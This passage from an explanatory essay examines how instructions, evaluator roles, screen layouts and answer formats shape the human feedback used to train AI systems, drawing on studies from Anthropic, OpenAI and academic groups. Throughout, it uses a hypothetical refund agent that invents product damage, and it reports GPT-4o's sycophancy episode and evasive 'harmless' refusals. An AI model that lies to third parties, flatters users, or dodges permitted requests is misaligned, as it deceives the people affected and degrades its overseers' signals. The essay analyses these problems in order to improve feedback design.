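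Buyl and colleagues distinguish between consensus, conflict and indifference among principles. Suppose an evaluator judges the refund example by two principles, "be helpful" and "be honest". If the choice is between the honest request and doing nothing, there is consensus, because helpfulness favours the request and honesty has no bearing on the choice. The evaluator then has nothing to decide. If the choice is between the honest request and the invented story, the principles conflict, because they favour different options. If two honest letters differ only in their greeting, there is indifference, because neither principle favours either one. Adding principles reduces indifference but is likely to create more conflict.

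To measure how often each situation occurs, they took human choices from two public datasets, the harmlessness portion of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o model decide which of two responses better followed each of 21 principles, such as rejecting cruelty and respecting human rights. Principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. Even when the principles agreed on a response, people chose the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% of the time in the PKU data.

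Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. The evaluators were not working from those 21 principles. Neither dataset came with a complete list, and Anthropic had said that it largely let its workers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, so an evaluator may have had a good reason that wasn't among the 21. The "consensus" also depends on GPT-4o's interpretation of the principles, which other models don't always share. GPT-4o's own choices went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but those of two other leading models at the time, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so in about 7–16% of cases. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that relying on GPT-4o is a weakness, and that judging even a single principle can take discretion.

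*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) instead describes the same choices as people misreading or ignoring the text of the principles. That description would be fair for Röttger and colleagues' prescriptive group, who had guidelines, but it doesn't seem to fit people who never had the text.

The results on conflicts between principles depend less on the word "arbitrary" and are more useful to a developer. For each pair of principles, Buyl and colleagues counted how often the human choice agreed with each one when the two conflicted. They then used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn those counts into a weight for each principle, treating the principles as the competitors instead of the outputs.

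In Anthropic's data, the principles with the most weight were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Those with the least were being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. Helpfulness presumably ranks low because this part of the dataset focused on avoiding harm. Every principle prevailed in some conflicts and was overridden in others, so evaluators weren't following a strict hierarchy.

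The PKU data also show that naming a criterion changes the priorities reflected in the labels. The dataset records a general preference, as well as which response was more helpful and which was safer. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by weight for each type of label and counted how many pairs of principles swapped places. Compared with the ranking for general preference, about 26% of pairs swapped under "more helpful" and about 32% under "safer". Both figures are well above zero, though the difference between them is within the margin of error. A developer who asks only for the "better" response therefore gets a set of priorities that matches neither criterion.

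Reward models learned the human priorities fairly well, with 14–21% of pairs in a different order from the human one. The language models trained against those reward models did much worse, at 44–71%, and were no closer to the human order than before training. Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not be enough to pass human discretion on to a language model. But their measurement may exaggerate the problem, because they asked each model which of two responses was better, whereas RLHF trains a model to write good responses. A model could have learned to write in line with people's priorities without getting better at judging between two responses.

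### Whose judgement is it?

Steve Coyne argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that whether an evaluator who departs from a principle has made a mistake depends on what developers want evaluators for, which they rarely state.

The meaning of a disagreement depends on what developers want from evaluators. They may want evaluators to apply the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time to review. They may want evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may want evaluators to exercise authority, like a small legislature whose decisions count because of whom its members represent.

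| Role of the evaluators | If an evaluator disagrees with the developer | If evaluators disagree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgement | The evaluator is wrong | Someone has misjudged what the developer wants |
| Evidence about a fact | Either could be wrong | Someone is wrong about the fact |
| Evidence about a community's views | The developer's opinion isn't the standard | Nobody need be wrong, since communities are divided |
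| Exercising authority | The developer should normally give way | Nobody need be wrong, and a fair procedure has to settle it |

Suppose 60 out of 100 evaluators accept the agent's lie to the shop. If the developer hired them to apply a company policy that forbids lying, the developer can overrule all 60. If the developer wanted to know what the public thinks, the useful result is the 60% figure, and recording only "acceptable" leaves out the 40% who did not accept the lie. If the evaluators have the authority to decide, a majority vote may bind the developer, though Coyne notes that philosophers disagree about whether majority rule is always fair. If the developer instead asked a factual question, such as whether the agent knew that the goods were undamaged, there is a different reason to take the majority's answer, which goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. When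 each evaluator has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority of a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time.

The roles also call for different instructions. Coyne suggests "Which best fits company policy?" for extension and "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" for evidence about a community. For authority, a developer might ask whether the system should be able to produce the output at all. Quality checks have to match the role too. Comparing evaluators' answers with the developer's own is sensible for extension, but it defeats the purpose if the evaluators are there to represent the public, because it removes those whose views differ from the developer's.

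Coyne classes InstructGPT as a case of extension, and Ouyang and colleagues describe it in much the same way, writing that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers". Anthropic's work from the same year looks more like a case of evidence, because its researchers let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not select them for agreement. OpenAI's screening might have rejected a candidate who kept approving of white lies to big companies, while Anthropic's approach would have treated that candidate's answers as information.

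Neither group could easily claim authority. Coyne thinks evaluators would need to be selected randomly or representatively, and the developer would need to have agreed to be bound by their decisions. Of the 19 OpenAI labellers who answered a demographic survey, about three-quarters were under 35. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. They were not chosen to represent the people who would use the models. On Coyne's account, a developer who selects evaluators for agreement and then tells the public that "people" decided what the system may do is shifting responsibility onto workers who never had the power to decide.

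Some instructions fit several roles, so evaluators have to guess which one to take. Coyne's example is OpenAI's request to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One evaluator might apply the company's idea of harm, another their own, and a third the general public's. Coyne calls the result fragmentation and suggests that it may partly explain why agreement between evaluators is often low.

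The example is a little unfair to OpenAI, since that sentence came with about a page of definitions and rules for trade-offs. All 19 labellers in the survey said that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, but people can find the same instruction clear and still read it differently. Each of the three labellers above would have ticked "agree". The guidance also ended by telling labellers to use their best judgement, which leaves open whether that meant their judgement of right and wrong or of what OpenAI wanted.

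In Röttger and colleagues' terms, prescriptive instructions suit extension, and descriptive ones suit gathering evidence about a community. Neither term separates reporting an opinion from casting a vote, although people may well answer differently when they believe they are setting a rule for others.

### Telling people that they are training an AI

Some evidence that written instructions and the stated purpose change people's judgements comes from the ultimatum game, which economists use to study fairness. One player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other player accepts, both get their share, and if the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People often reject offers of less than about 30% of the sum, although someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

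*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which participants responded to offers from other people or from an AI. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Participants who were told that their choices would train an AI to make proposals changed their behaviour to teach it to make fair offers, whether or not they stood to benefit from the training. The researchers later invited people back to play again and told them that their answers would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI in the first session continued to behave differently.

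*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), an earlier paper by the same team, analysed data from 213 people who each played 24 rounds in which they were offered $1 to $6 out of $10. About half knew that they were training an AI they would meet in a later session. They rejected more of the unfair offers, those of $3 or less, than the control group did. The reported test statistic corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.36 standard deviations, usually considered small to moderate. The two groups responded alike to offers of $4 or more, so knowing about the training seems to have made people stricter only about unfair offers. A second experiment found the same pattern among people who were training an AI that only others would face.

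The researchers describe this as a willingness to give up money for fairness, but the sacrifice in the first experiment was tiny. They picked one round at random and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it. Turning down $3 cost at most 15 cents, and only if that round was picked. Only the training group saw a picture of a webcam on the screen as a reminder, so some of the effect could come from a feeling of being watched.

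The participants' motives are also uncertain. Washington University in St. Louis reports that the team did not ask them why they acted that way. Kool suggested that the task may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, with little thought for what the AI would do later. Treiman and colleagues interpret the persistence of the behaviour as a habit, but people who remember rejecting $2 last time may also want to be consistent.

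People who know they are training a system don't necessarily push it towards fairness. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

How far does this apply to paid evaluators? They nearly always know that their answers will train a system, so they have no uninformed state from which to shift. The contrast in the experiments is closer to the one between paid evaluators and ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button without thinking about training. If the effect carries over, the two groups could judge the same output differently, and a developer who pools their answers would be mixing two standards. (Ratings from users differ in many other ways, so a gap between the groups wouldn't prove that awareness of training caused it.)

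Paid evaluators also do a different task from the participants in the 2023 experiment. Those participants played a game in which they decided about their own money, and the researchers did not tell them what the AI was supposed to learn. A paid evaluator usually judges something that happened to somebody else and has written guidance to follow. Evaluators' earnings may depend on satisfying the developer, and that incentive could easily outweigh any wish to improve the system's morals. They may also work for months, whereas the experiment took six minutes. Long practice might strengthen a habit of judging strictly, or it might make them forget the purpose altogether.

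Treiman and colleagues regard the shift as a problem for developers who want an unbiased record of human preferences. They are right if the developer wants to predict what people do when nothing depends on their choices. But a developer who wants to know how a system should behave may prefer the answers people give when they think about its future conduct. Under Coyne's authority role, an evaluator who considers the consequences of a general rule is doing the job properly.

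In the refund example, a customer who hears about one invented scratch may let it pass. The same person might refuse if the developer explained that the answer would help decide whether every customer's agent could invent damage. They would then be judging a policy that would cost shops a lot of money and perhaps make refunds harder to get for customers whose goods arrived broken. Nobody has tested whether evaluators make this switch. If they do, a developer will need to decide which judgement it wants before telling evaluators what their answers are for.

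## How do screen layout and answer format change the labels?

After settling on a question and writing the instructions, a developer still has to decide what to put on each screen, in what order, and which answer buttons to offer. These choices can change the labels. When researchers showed people the same tweets and definitions in five different screen arrangements, the share of "offensive" labels ranged from 52% to 59%.

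### The same tweets on five sets of screens

For *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues recruited 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone first read the same tutorial, with definitions and examples. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of five arrangements and gave them up to 50 tweets. Three people labelled each tweet under each arrangement, so each arrangement produced about 9,000 labels for hate speech and 9,000 for offensive language.

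In the one-screen arrangement, evaluators saw "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither" together and could tick both of the first two. In the two split arrangements, they answered one question about a tweet, then saw the same tweet again with the other question. In the two block arrangements, they answered one question for all their tweets, then went through them all again with the other question.

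The researchers trained a separate model on the labels from each arrangement, using BERT, a language model often used to classify text. They tested each model on 750 tweets it had not seen, whose labels were pooled from all five arrangements. The last two columns show balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it, for which guessing would score 50%.

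| Arrangement | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Split, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Split, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| Blocks, hate speech first | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| Blocks, offensive first | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

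The arrangements were assigned at random, and the tweets and definitions were the same, so the screens probably caused the differences in the first two columns. It is much harder to tell which features of the screens were responsible.

The one-screen arrangement produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. They suggest that evaluators may have ticked "hate speech", which came first in the list, without considering the second box. Alternatively, seeing the two categories together may have made people think harder about the difference and pick one. The tutorial may have encouraged them to pick only one, because it defined offensive language as language that does not meet the requirements for hate speech, although it also said that some tweets contain both.

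The experiment can't separate these explanations. Kern and colleagues write that they should have included a sixth arrangement with the options in reverse order. Even that would leave another difference, because people with split screens had to answer both questions, while people with one screen could finish after a single tick.

The block arrangements have a similar problem. Whichever question came second got fewer "yes" answers, by 4.6 percentage points for offensive language and 1.7 for hate speech. Kern and colleagues think people may have been tired or bored by then. But people had also already seen every tweet and answered a different question about it, and either could have changed their answers. To isolate the effect of tiredness, the researchers would need another group who answered the second question after 50 unrelated judgements.

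Kern and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, by Beck and three of the same team, in which people labelled 40% of tweets offensive on one screen and 34–35% on two. Layout affected offensive-language labels in both experiments, but in opposite directions, so a developer can't assume that a single screen always lowers the share of tweets labelled offensive.

The effects on the trained models were smaller than those on the labels. Balanced accuracy varied by 3 points for offensive language and 2.3 for hate speech. On a second measure, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive tweet above a randomly chosen negative one, the models ranged from 0.846 to 0.866 for offensive language and from 0.794 to 0.806 for hate speech. The model trained on the one-screen labels, which Kern and colleagues describe as the best for hate speech, led by 0.003 on the second measure but came fourth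 out of five on balanced accuracy.

Models with similar accuracy can make different mistakes, so the researchers also compared their predictions using Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, this measure corrects agreement for chance. For offensive language, the majority labels from the four multi-screen arrangements agreed with each other at 0.70–0.74 and with the one-screen labels at 0.63–0.66. After training, agreement among the four multi-screen models rose to 0.86–0.90, while their agreement with the one-screen model was only 0.68–0.75. Training may have averaged out many of the chance differences between individual evaluators but kept the difference that came from the screen. The hate-speech models did not show this gap between multi-screen and one-screen models, so the pattern may not be general.

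These results don't show which of the five arrangements gives the right labels, because there was no independent standard for whether a tweet was offensive. Kern and colleagues don't recommend any arrangement over the others. They suggest that developers vary the layout when they collect labels and record what they did.

### What the evaluator saw before

Order affects judgements of some moral dilemmas more than it affected judgements of the tweets. In the best-known dilemma, the trolley problem, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In Push, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. People usually judge pushing more harshly, but how harshly they judge diverting the boxcar depends on which case they read first.

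*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared professional philosophers with two other groups and found order effects of similar size in all three. Schwitzgebel's blog post about the work, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), describes what seems to happen. People who read Push first say that pushing is bad, and then tend to say the same about flipping the switch. People who read Switch first say that flipping the switch is fine, but they "dig in their heels" and don't accept pushing.

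In a follow-up experiment, reported in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each rated Switch and one harsher case, either Push or a version in which the bystander drops someone through a trapdoor, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Since 4 means "neither good nor bad", the average rating of the same act moved from slightly good to slightly bad. Push moved much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. When people read Switch first, 24% gave it the same rating as Push, compared with 45% when they read it second.

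The order of the cases affected philosophers no less than the others, including philosophers who said they were experts on the trolley problem or already had a stable opinion about it. Among 99 professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. The gap was bigger than among the other philosophers, though the difference could be due to chance. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) reports that later studies have confirmed the finding about philosophers.

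Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of their participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the rest, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much.

In the 2012 experiment, the order of the cases affected philosophers' views even after they had read all of them. At the end, the researchers asked about the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good result than as a side effect of it. The doctrine would justify treating Push and Switch differently. Of the philosophers who had read Switch first, 62% endorsed it, against 46% of those who had read Push first. This difference is hard to explain as learning. Reading Push first might draw attention to the fact that Switch also involves killing one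 person to save five, which would make a harsher rating for Switch better informed. But then people who had read all the cases should end up with the same views whatever the order.

This result did not recur in the follow-up, where the figures were 59% and 62%. But only 66 philosophers in the follow-up were tested under conditions close to the original ones, too few to show that the first result was wrong. The evidence that order changes people's principles is therefore weak, though there is strong evidence that it changes their judgements of particular cases.

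The trolley results also complicate the idea that people reveal what they really think when they judge two cases together. Seeing both of Kneer and Machery's stories about the two mothers removed most of the effect of luck. In the trolley experiments, many people also gave two cases the same rating, but whether they did so depended on which case they had read first. People who want to be consistent can change either of their two verdicts.

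Evaluators of AI systems usually work through a queue. Someone who has just condemned an agent for inventing damage may be harsher on an agent that called a scuffed box "damaged packaging" than they would have been at the start of the day. The shift may be smaller than in trolley problems, which philosophers designed to bring intuitions into conflict. But if every evaluator sees the items in the same order, their judgements may all shift in the same direction.

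### Ratings and choices

The answer format also affects what evaluators compare an output with. When they rate a single output, they have to compare it with the instructions or with some idea of a good output, but when they choose between two, they can compare them with each other.

For *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings and choices on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowd workers rated answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw each pair together and chose the better answer or marked them equal. Both groups had the same instructions to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own judgement. The researchers converted the ratings into choices, so that an answer rated 5 beat an answer rated 4, and compared these with the second group's choices.

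The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of pairs. When the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model do both tasks on a larger set, the figure was 58%.

In most of the conflicting cases, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The human evaluators' ratings and choices produced opposite winners for only 14.2% of pairs. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time.

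Some of the remaining conflict arose because different people did the rating and the choosing. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others, giving half a point if only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Applying the same scoring to their figures gives about 63% agreement between the ratings and the choices. By this rough measure, changing both the format and the people produced no more disagreement than changing the people alone. The format may still have had some effect, because the second comparison used the combined answers of three people on each side, and two sets of combined answers should agree more than one person's answers agree with a group's.

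GPT-3.5 avoids this problem, because the same model gave both kinds of judgement. But it had a different weakness. The researchers asked it about each pair twice, with the answers in both orders, and recorded a tie if its choice changed. This happened for 47.1% of pairs, so nearly half the time the model's preference depended on which answer came first. (GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and newer models may do better.)

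The evaluators' explanations give better evidence that the format changes what people look for. In one task, the instructions asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that followed a long list of rules, and both of Alpaca's answers broke them. Two out of three people who compared the answers preferred the second. One wrote that it managed "to make a riddle out of it" and that the first was boring in comparison. The people who rated the answers separately had only the instructions to compare each one with. They gave the first a 4 and the second a 2, and their comments on the second were mostly about the rules it had broken.

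If this happens often, the format will affect judgements of permissibility. Someone who rates the agent's invented story about damaged goods on its own may check it against what the customer said, while someone who sees it beside a weak, one-line request for a refund may just choose the more convincing letter. Bansal and colleagues give only a few such examples, so it is unclear how common the pattern is.

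They also tested whether the format affects training. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices. For each new instruction, Alpaca wrote 64 answers, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Human evaluators then compared these picks with answers from an older OpenAI model, using both ratings and choices. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

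| Reward model trained on | Gain when people choose | Gain when people rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Choices | 11.2 | 4.3 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that an evaluation favours the system trained on feedback in the same format. The human results only half support this. The reward model trained on choices did much better when people chose between answers, but the two models were practically tied when people rated answers, since a gap of 0.7 points on 553 instructions could easily be chance. The reversal is clearer in a second experiment, which used a different reward model and GPT-3.5 as the judge. When GPT-3.5 rated the answers, the ratings-trained system won 47.7% of comparisons and the choices-trained system won 42.0%. When it chose between them, the figures were 43.9% and 47.3%. Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern after converting the ratings into choices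 before training, so the training formula doesn't explain the reversal. But GPT-3.5 provided both the training feedback and the final judgements in these experiments, and the reversal might be less clear with human evaluators.

By contrast, Kern and colleagues found that models did no better on labels from the screen layout they were trained on than on labels from other layouts. Perhaps layout mostly affects how readily people tick a box, while switching from rating to choosing affects which qualities they notice, but neither experiment tested this. A developer can guard against improvements that depend on the format by testing a system with a different format from the one used to train it, and being suspicious of any improvement that disappears.

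### Marking the words

Ratings and choices both reduce a long answer to one judgement. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, December 2025) tests a more detailed format. Four evaluators highlighted passages they liked or disliked in pairs of answers, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose the better answer. They averaged 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a simple choice, presumably because they spent most of the time reading the two long answers in both formats.

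Annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (a kappa of 0.47) but hardly at all on exactly which passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues don't regard the disagreement over passages as a failure, because they hadn't asked anyone to mark every fault. Two people who highlight different sentences may each agree with the other's complaint.

The team then had the language model rewrite the disliked passages one at a time and trained it to prefer each new version to the one before. In 263 comparisons by human evaluators, the resulting system scored 1634 on an Elo scale, against 1465 for a system trained on ordinary choices. On the usual chess version of that scale, this gap means the first system would win about 73% of the time, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true gap could be close to zero.

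The format explains only part of the improvement. The model trained on highlights also learned from rewritten answers, which were often better than anything it would have produced unaided, and it had an extra round of training on finished rewrites. Because the same evaluators marked passages before choosing, we can't tell from the experiment whether the marking changed their choices. It may well have, since someone who has just highlighted five faults in one answer might feel bound to prefer the other.

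An evaluator reading the refund agent's letter could highlight the sentence about damaged goods, tick "false" and still say that the letter was otherwise well written. A single "good" button doesn't allow this.

### The thumbs-up button

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. In a passage that lennxa reproduces in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

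OpenAI said on 2 May that the ChatGPT update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under replies. The update's changes, including this one, had together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", according to the statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

A new signal can weaken an old one even if the old one stays the same. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply two points higher. If training uses a weighted average of the two, the frank reply stays ahead only while the thumbs count for less than a third of the total. (The numbers are invented, and OpenAI may combine its signals differently.)

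The update that added thumbs ratings as a training signal also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. This hedged account of the company's own failure is good evidence that it used the ratings for training, but weaker evidence about how much of the sycophancy they caused.

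A thumbs-up shows that a user who chose to press the button liked a reply at that moment, but not why they liked it, whether the reply was accurate, or whether they still thought well of it a week later. Someone who wants to send an angry email may be delighted with a reply that encourages them, then regret the email the next morning. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI acknowledged that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

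A thumbs-down may be more informative than a thumbs-up. OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", which seems reasonable when someone has just received a useless or rude reply. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because people can be pleased with a correct answer or with being told they were right.

OpenAI also used thumbs ratings to help decide whether to release updates. It described testing a promising model on a small number of users and comparing aggregate figures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter from their ratings should do well on a test that counts thumbs ratings. Bansal and colleagues warned about the same problem, but here there are millions of potential evaluators instead of a few dozen.

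*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some of the people OpenAI had asked to try the model before release said it seemed slightly "off", but positive results from users persuaded the company to go ahead. The testers' instructions were to focus on tone and style, and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. Testers could express a vague unease that a thumbs button would not have captured, but they were not asked a question that would have turned it into a specific objection.

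If an agent got a customer a refund by falsely claiming that a product was damaged, the customer would have an obvious reason to press thumbs-up, but the shop would have no way to rate what the agent did.

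## What happens when effectiveness and permissibility are asked separately?

One way to fix the ambiguous "good" button is to replace it with two buttons, "It worked" and "It was allowed". The evaluator sees them below the record of what the refund agent did and can press either, both or neither. The refund example includes a case for each of these four possible answers.

| "It worked" | "It was allowed" | Case that fits |
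|---|---|---|
| Pressed | Pressed | The agent states the true facts and the shop pays |
| Pressed | Not pressed | The agent invents damage and the shop pays |
| Not pressed | Pressed | The agent states the true facts and the shop refuses, or the agent does nothing |
| Not pressed | Not pressed | The agent invents damage and the shop refuses |

A single "good" button merges some of these rows, so the developer would lose information even if every evaluator pressed it only for an honest refund. Suppose one agent always tells the truth and gets the refund 60% of the time, and another always gets the refund but lies in 40% of cases. Evaluators would press "good" 60% of the time for each. With separate buttons for whether the action worked and whether it was allowed, the first agent would score 60% and 100%, and the second 100% and 60%. The developer could then see that the first agent needs to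 become more persuasive and the second needs to stop lying.

Separate buttons for effectiveness and permissibility still miss some distinctions. An honest agent that tried and failed gets the same ratings as one that never tried. If an agent sends five messages and lies in one, an evaluator who leaves "It was allowed" unpressed marks down all five.

### What evaluators may read into a second button

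With separate buttons for effectiveness and permissibility, an evaluator who is pleased about the refund but uneasy about the lie can record both reactions. They no longer have to approve of the lie to give credit for the refund.

However, success may still influence the answer about permission, just as the drowning influenced the judgements of Kneer and Machery's participants when they read only one story. An evaluator who has just pressed "It worked" could be similarly inclined to judge the agent favourably.

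Evaluators may also take the second button as a hint. People usually assume that a form asks a question for a reason, so a button marked "It was allowed" can make them suspect that some of the agent's actions weren't. Someone who would have passed a letter that calls a scuffed box "damaged packaging" may now reread it looking for trouble. The hint improves the label if the evaluator had overlooked a real lie, and makes it worse only if it leads them to object to an ordinary letter. A developer could estimate how often evaluators object wrongly by including some actions that are plainly fine and counting the objections to them.

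Asking the questions separately may also change the answer about effectiveness. An evaluator who would have withheld "good" from the invented story can press "It worked" without hesitation, because they can record their objection under the question about permissibility. The lie would then get more approval on the "It worked" button than it did on the single "good" button. This does no harm as long as the developer uses both answers, but anyone who later trains on the "It worked" column alone would reward fraud more strongly than before.

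### When nobody presses the button

An evaluator who doesn't press "It was allowed" may mean that the action wasn't allowed. They may also be unsure, or they may have pressed "It worked" and moved on without considering whether the action was allowed.

Suppose 100 evaluators judge an action and 70 press "It was allowed". Of the other 30, 5 object to the action, 10 can't tell whether the goods were damaged, and 15 didn't consider whether the action was allowed. The approval rate is 70% if the developer counts every unpressed button as a "no". It would be 93% (70 out of 75) if the developer could count only the evaluators who reached a decision.

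Now suppose the developer labels the button "It was not allowed" instead. The same 5 people object and press it, and the other 95 leave it alone, so approval appears to be 95%. Nobody's opinion has changed between 70% and 95%. The 25 people who were unsure or hadn't considered the question counted against the agent under one label and in its favour under the other. (The numbers are invented, and a button marked "not allowed" would probably also make some people more suspicious.)

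A developer can avoid much of this by requiring evaluators to answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell" to each question. This takes more clicks, and a bored evaluator may still click "yes" throughout, but the developer no longer has to guess what a blank answer meant.

### Two messages through one channel

We found no controlled comparison of one "good" button with separate buttons for effectiveness and permissibility, so the evidence for and against separating them is indirect. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, suggests that this gap may be because research on human feedback has concentrated on training algorithms and has often treated the interface as an implementation detail.

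Robotics researchers noticed early on that people will use a single feedback channel for several purposes if they have no other. In experiments from 2006 onwards, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal asked people to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake by giving it positive and negative rewards. The learning algorithm treated each reward as feedback on what the robot had just done, but many people also used rewards to steer what it did next, for example by rewarding an object they wanted it to pick up. The algorithm could not distinguish this guidance from feedback on past actions. When Thomaz and Breazeal gave people a separate way to direct the robot's attention, the robot learned faster.

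These experiments show that a designer's label for a channel doesn't determine what people use it for. An evaluator with only a "good" button may use it to send whatever message seems most urgent. The experiments concerned guidance and praise, which differ from permission and success, so they don't show that the two-button design works.

A more recent robotics experiment, *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to one half of the refund problem. It asked people to report what percentage of a task a robot had completed, in two online studies with 76 participants in total and another with 40 people in a public place. The reports showed whether the robot had succeeded and also identified behaviour that was unproductive but harmless, which also describes the refund agent that does nothing. Yu and colleagues found that giving these reports took participants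 no extra time or effort, and they think the signal is likely to be more consistent from person to person. However, progress is fairly concrete to estimate, and judging what a robot was entitled to do might well take longer.

### "More helpful" and "more harmful"

Since at least 2022, developers of language models have separated two questions, usually called helpfulness and harmlessness. These are similar to effectiveness and permissibility but not the same, because an answer can serve the user without achieving anything in the world, and an agent can exceed its authority without harming anybody.

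*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic's researchers collected judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness in separate sets of conversations. In one set, crowdworkers asked the model for help, advice or the completion of a task, and chose the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into harmful responses and chose the more harmful one. The researchers discarded comparisons in which the worker had marked only the weakest preference.

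*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), another Anthropic paper, describes the provoking task more fully. Participants were asked to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". After each turn, they saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers then trained a preference model to give the reply they chose a lower score than the other.

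Each conversation belonged to only one of the two sets, so no reply had to be judged on both questions. A refund letter in the helpfulness set, for example, would be judged on how useful it was, but not on whether it was honest.

Besides asking different questions, the two sets differed in how people's choices affected the conversation, which tended to improve in the helpfulness set and worsen in the harmfulness set. Anthropic's researchers had arranged it this way so that people could fully trick and exploit the model. They came to believe that this difference had made it difficult to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they recommended that other developers have people choose the better reply instead. Participants in the harmfulness set had also been asked to cause trouble, so they had reason to see a more harmful reply as a success. Some may have picked the reply that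 gave them the best opening for their next attempt, even if it wasn't the more harmful one.

A later audit of Anthropic's data, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), shows how easily the two questions can be merged again. The auditors sorted samples into "unhelpful", "harmful" and "acceptable". When they had 400 samples annotated a second time, the totals barely changed, with 184 labelled unhelpful the first time and 183 the second. But many samples received a different label the second time. Cohen's kappa, which is similar to Fleiss' kappa, was 0.50, and the category totals imply that the labels matched for roughly 70% of samples.

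In one of the disagreements that *Beyond the Safety Bundle* reproduces, one annotator called a reply harmful and the other called it unhelpful. They may not have disagreed at all, because a reply can be both, and the auditors' counts suggest that each sample went into only one category. With separate questions, both annotators could have called the reply harmful and unhelpful. Other disagreements would have remained, such as the one over a comment that one annotator thought harmful and the other thought acceptable.

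### The safest answer may be no answer

Asking about harm alone creates a different problem, because a system trained only on that question could learn to do nothing. The refund agent that does nothing gets the highest possible rating for permissibility. The equivalent for a language model is to dodge the request.

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic's researchers told crowdworkers to prefer thoughtfully harmless responses to evasively harmless ones. The researchers suspected that this instruction had lowered the harmlessness scores of a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, and had raised those of a model trained only to be helpful. If they were right, the scores changed because crowdworkers were judging harmlessness by a different standard, and scores from before and after the instruction do not measure the same thing.

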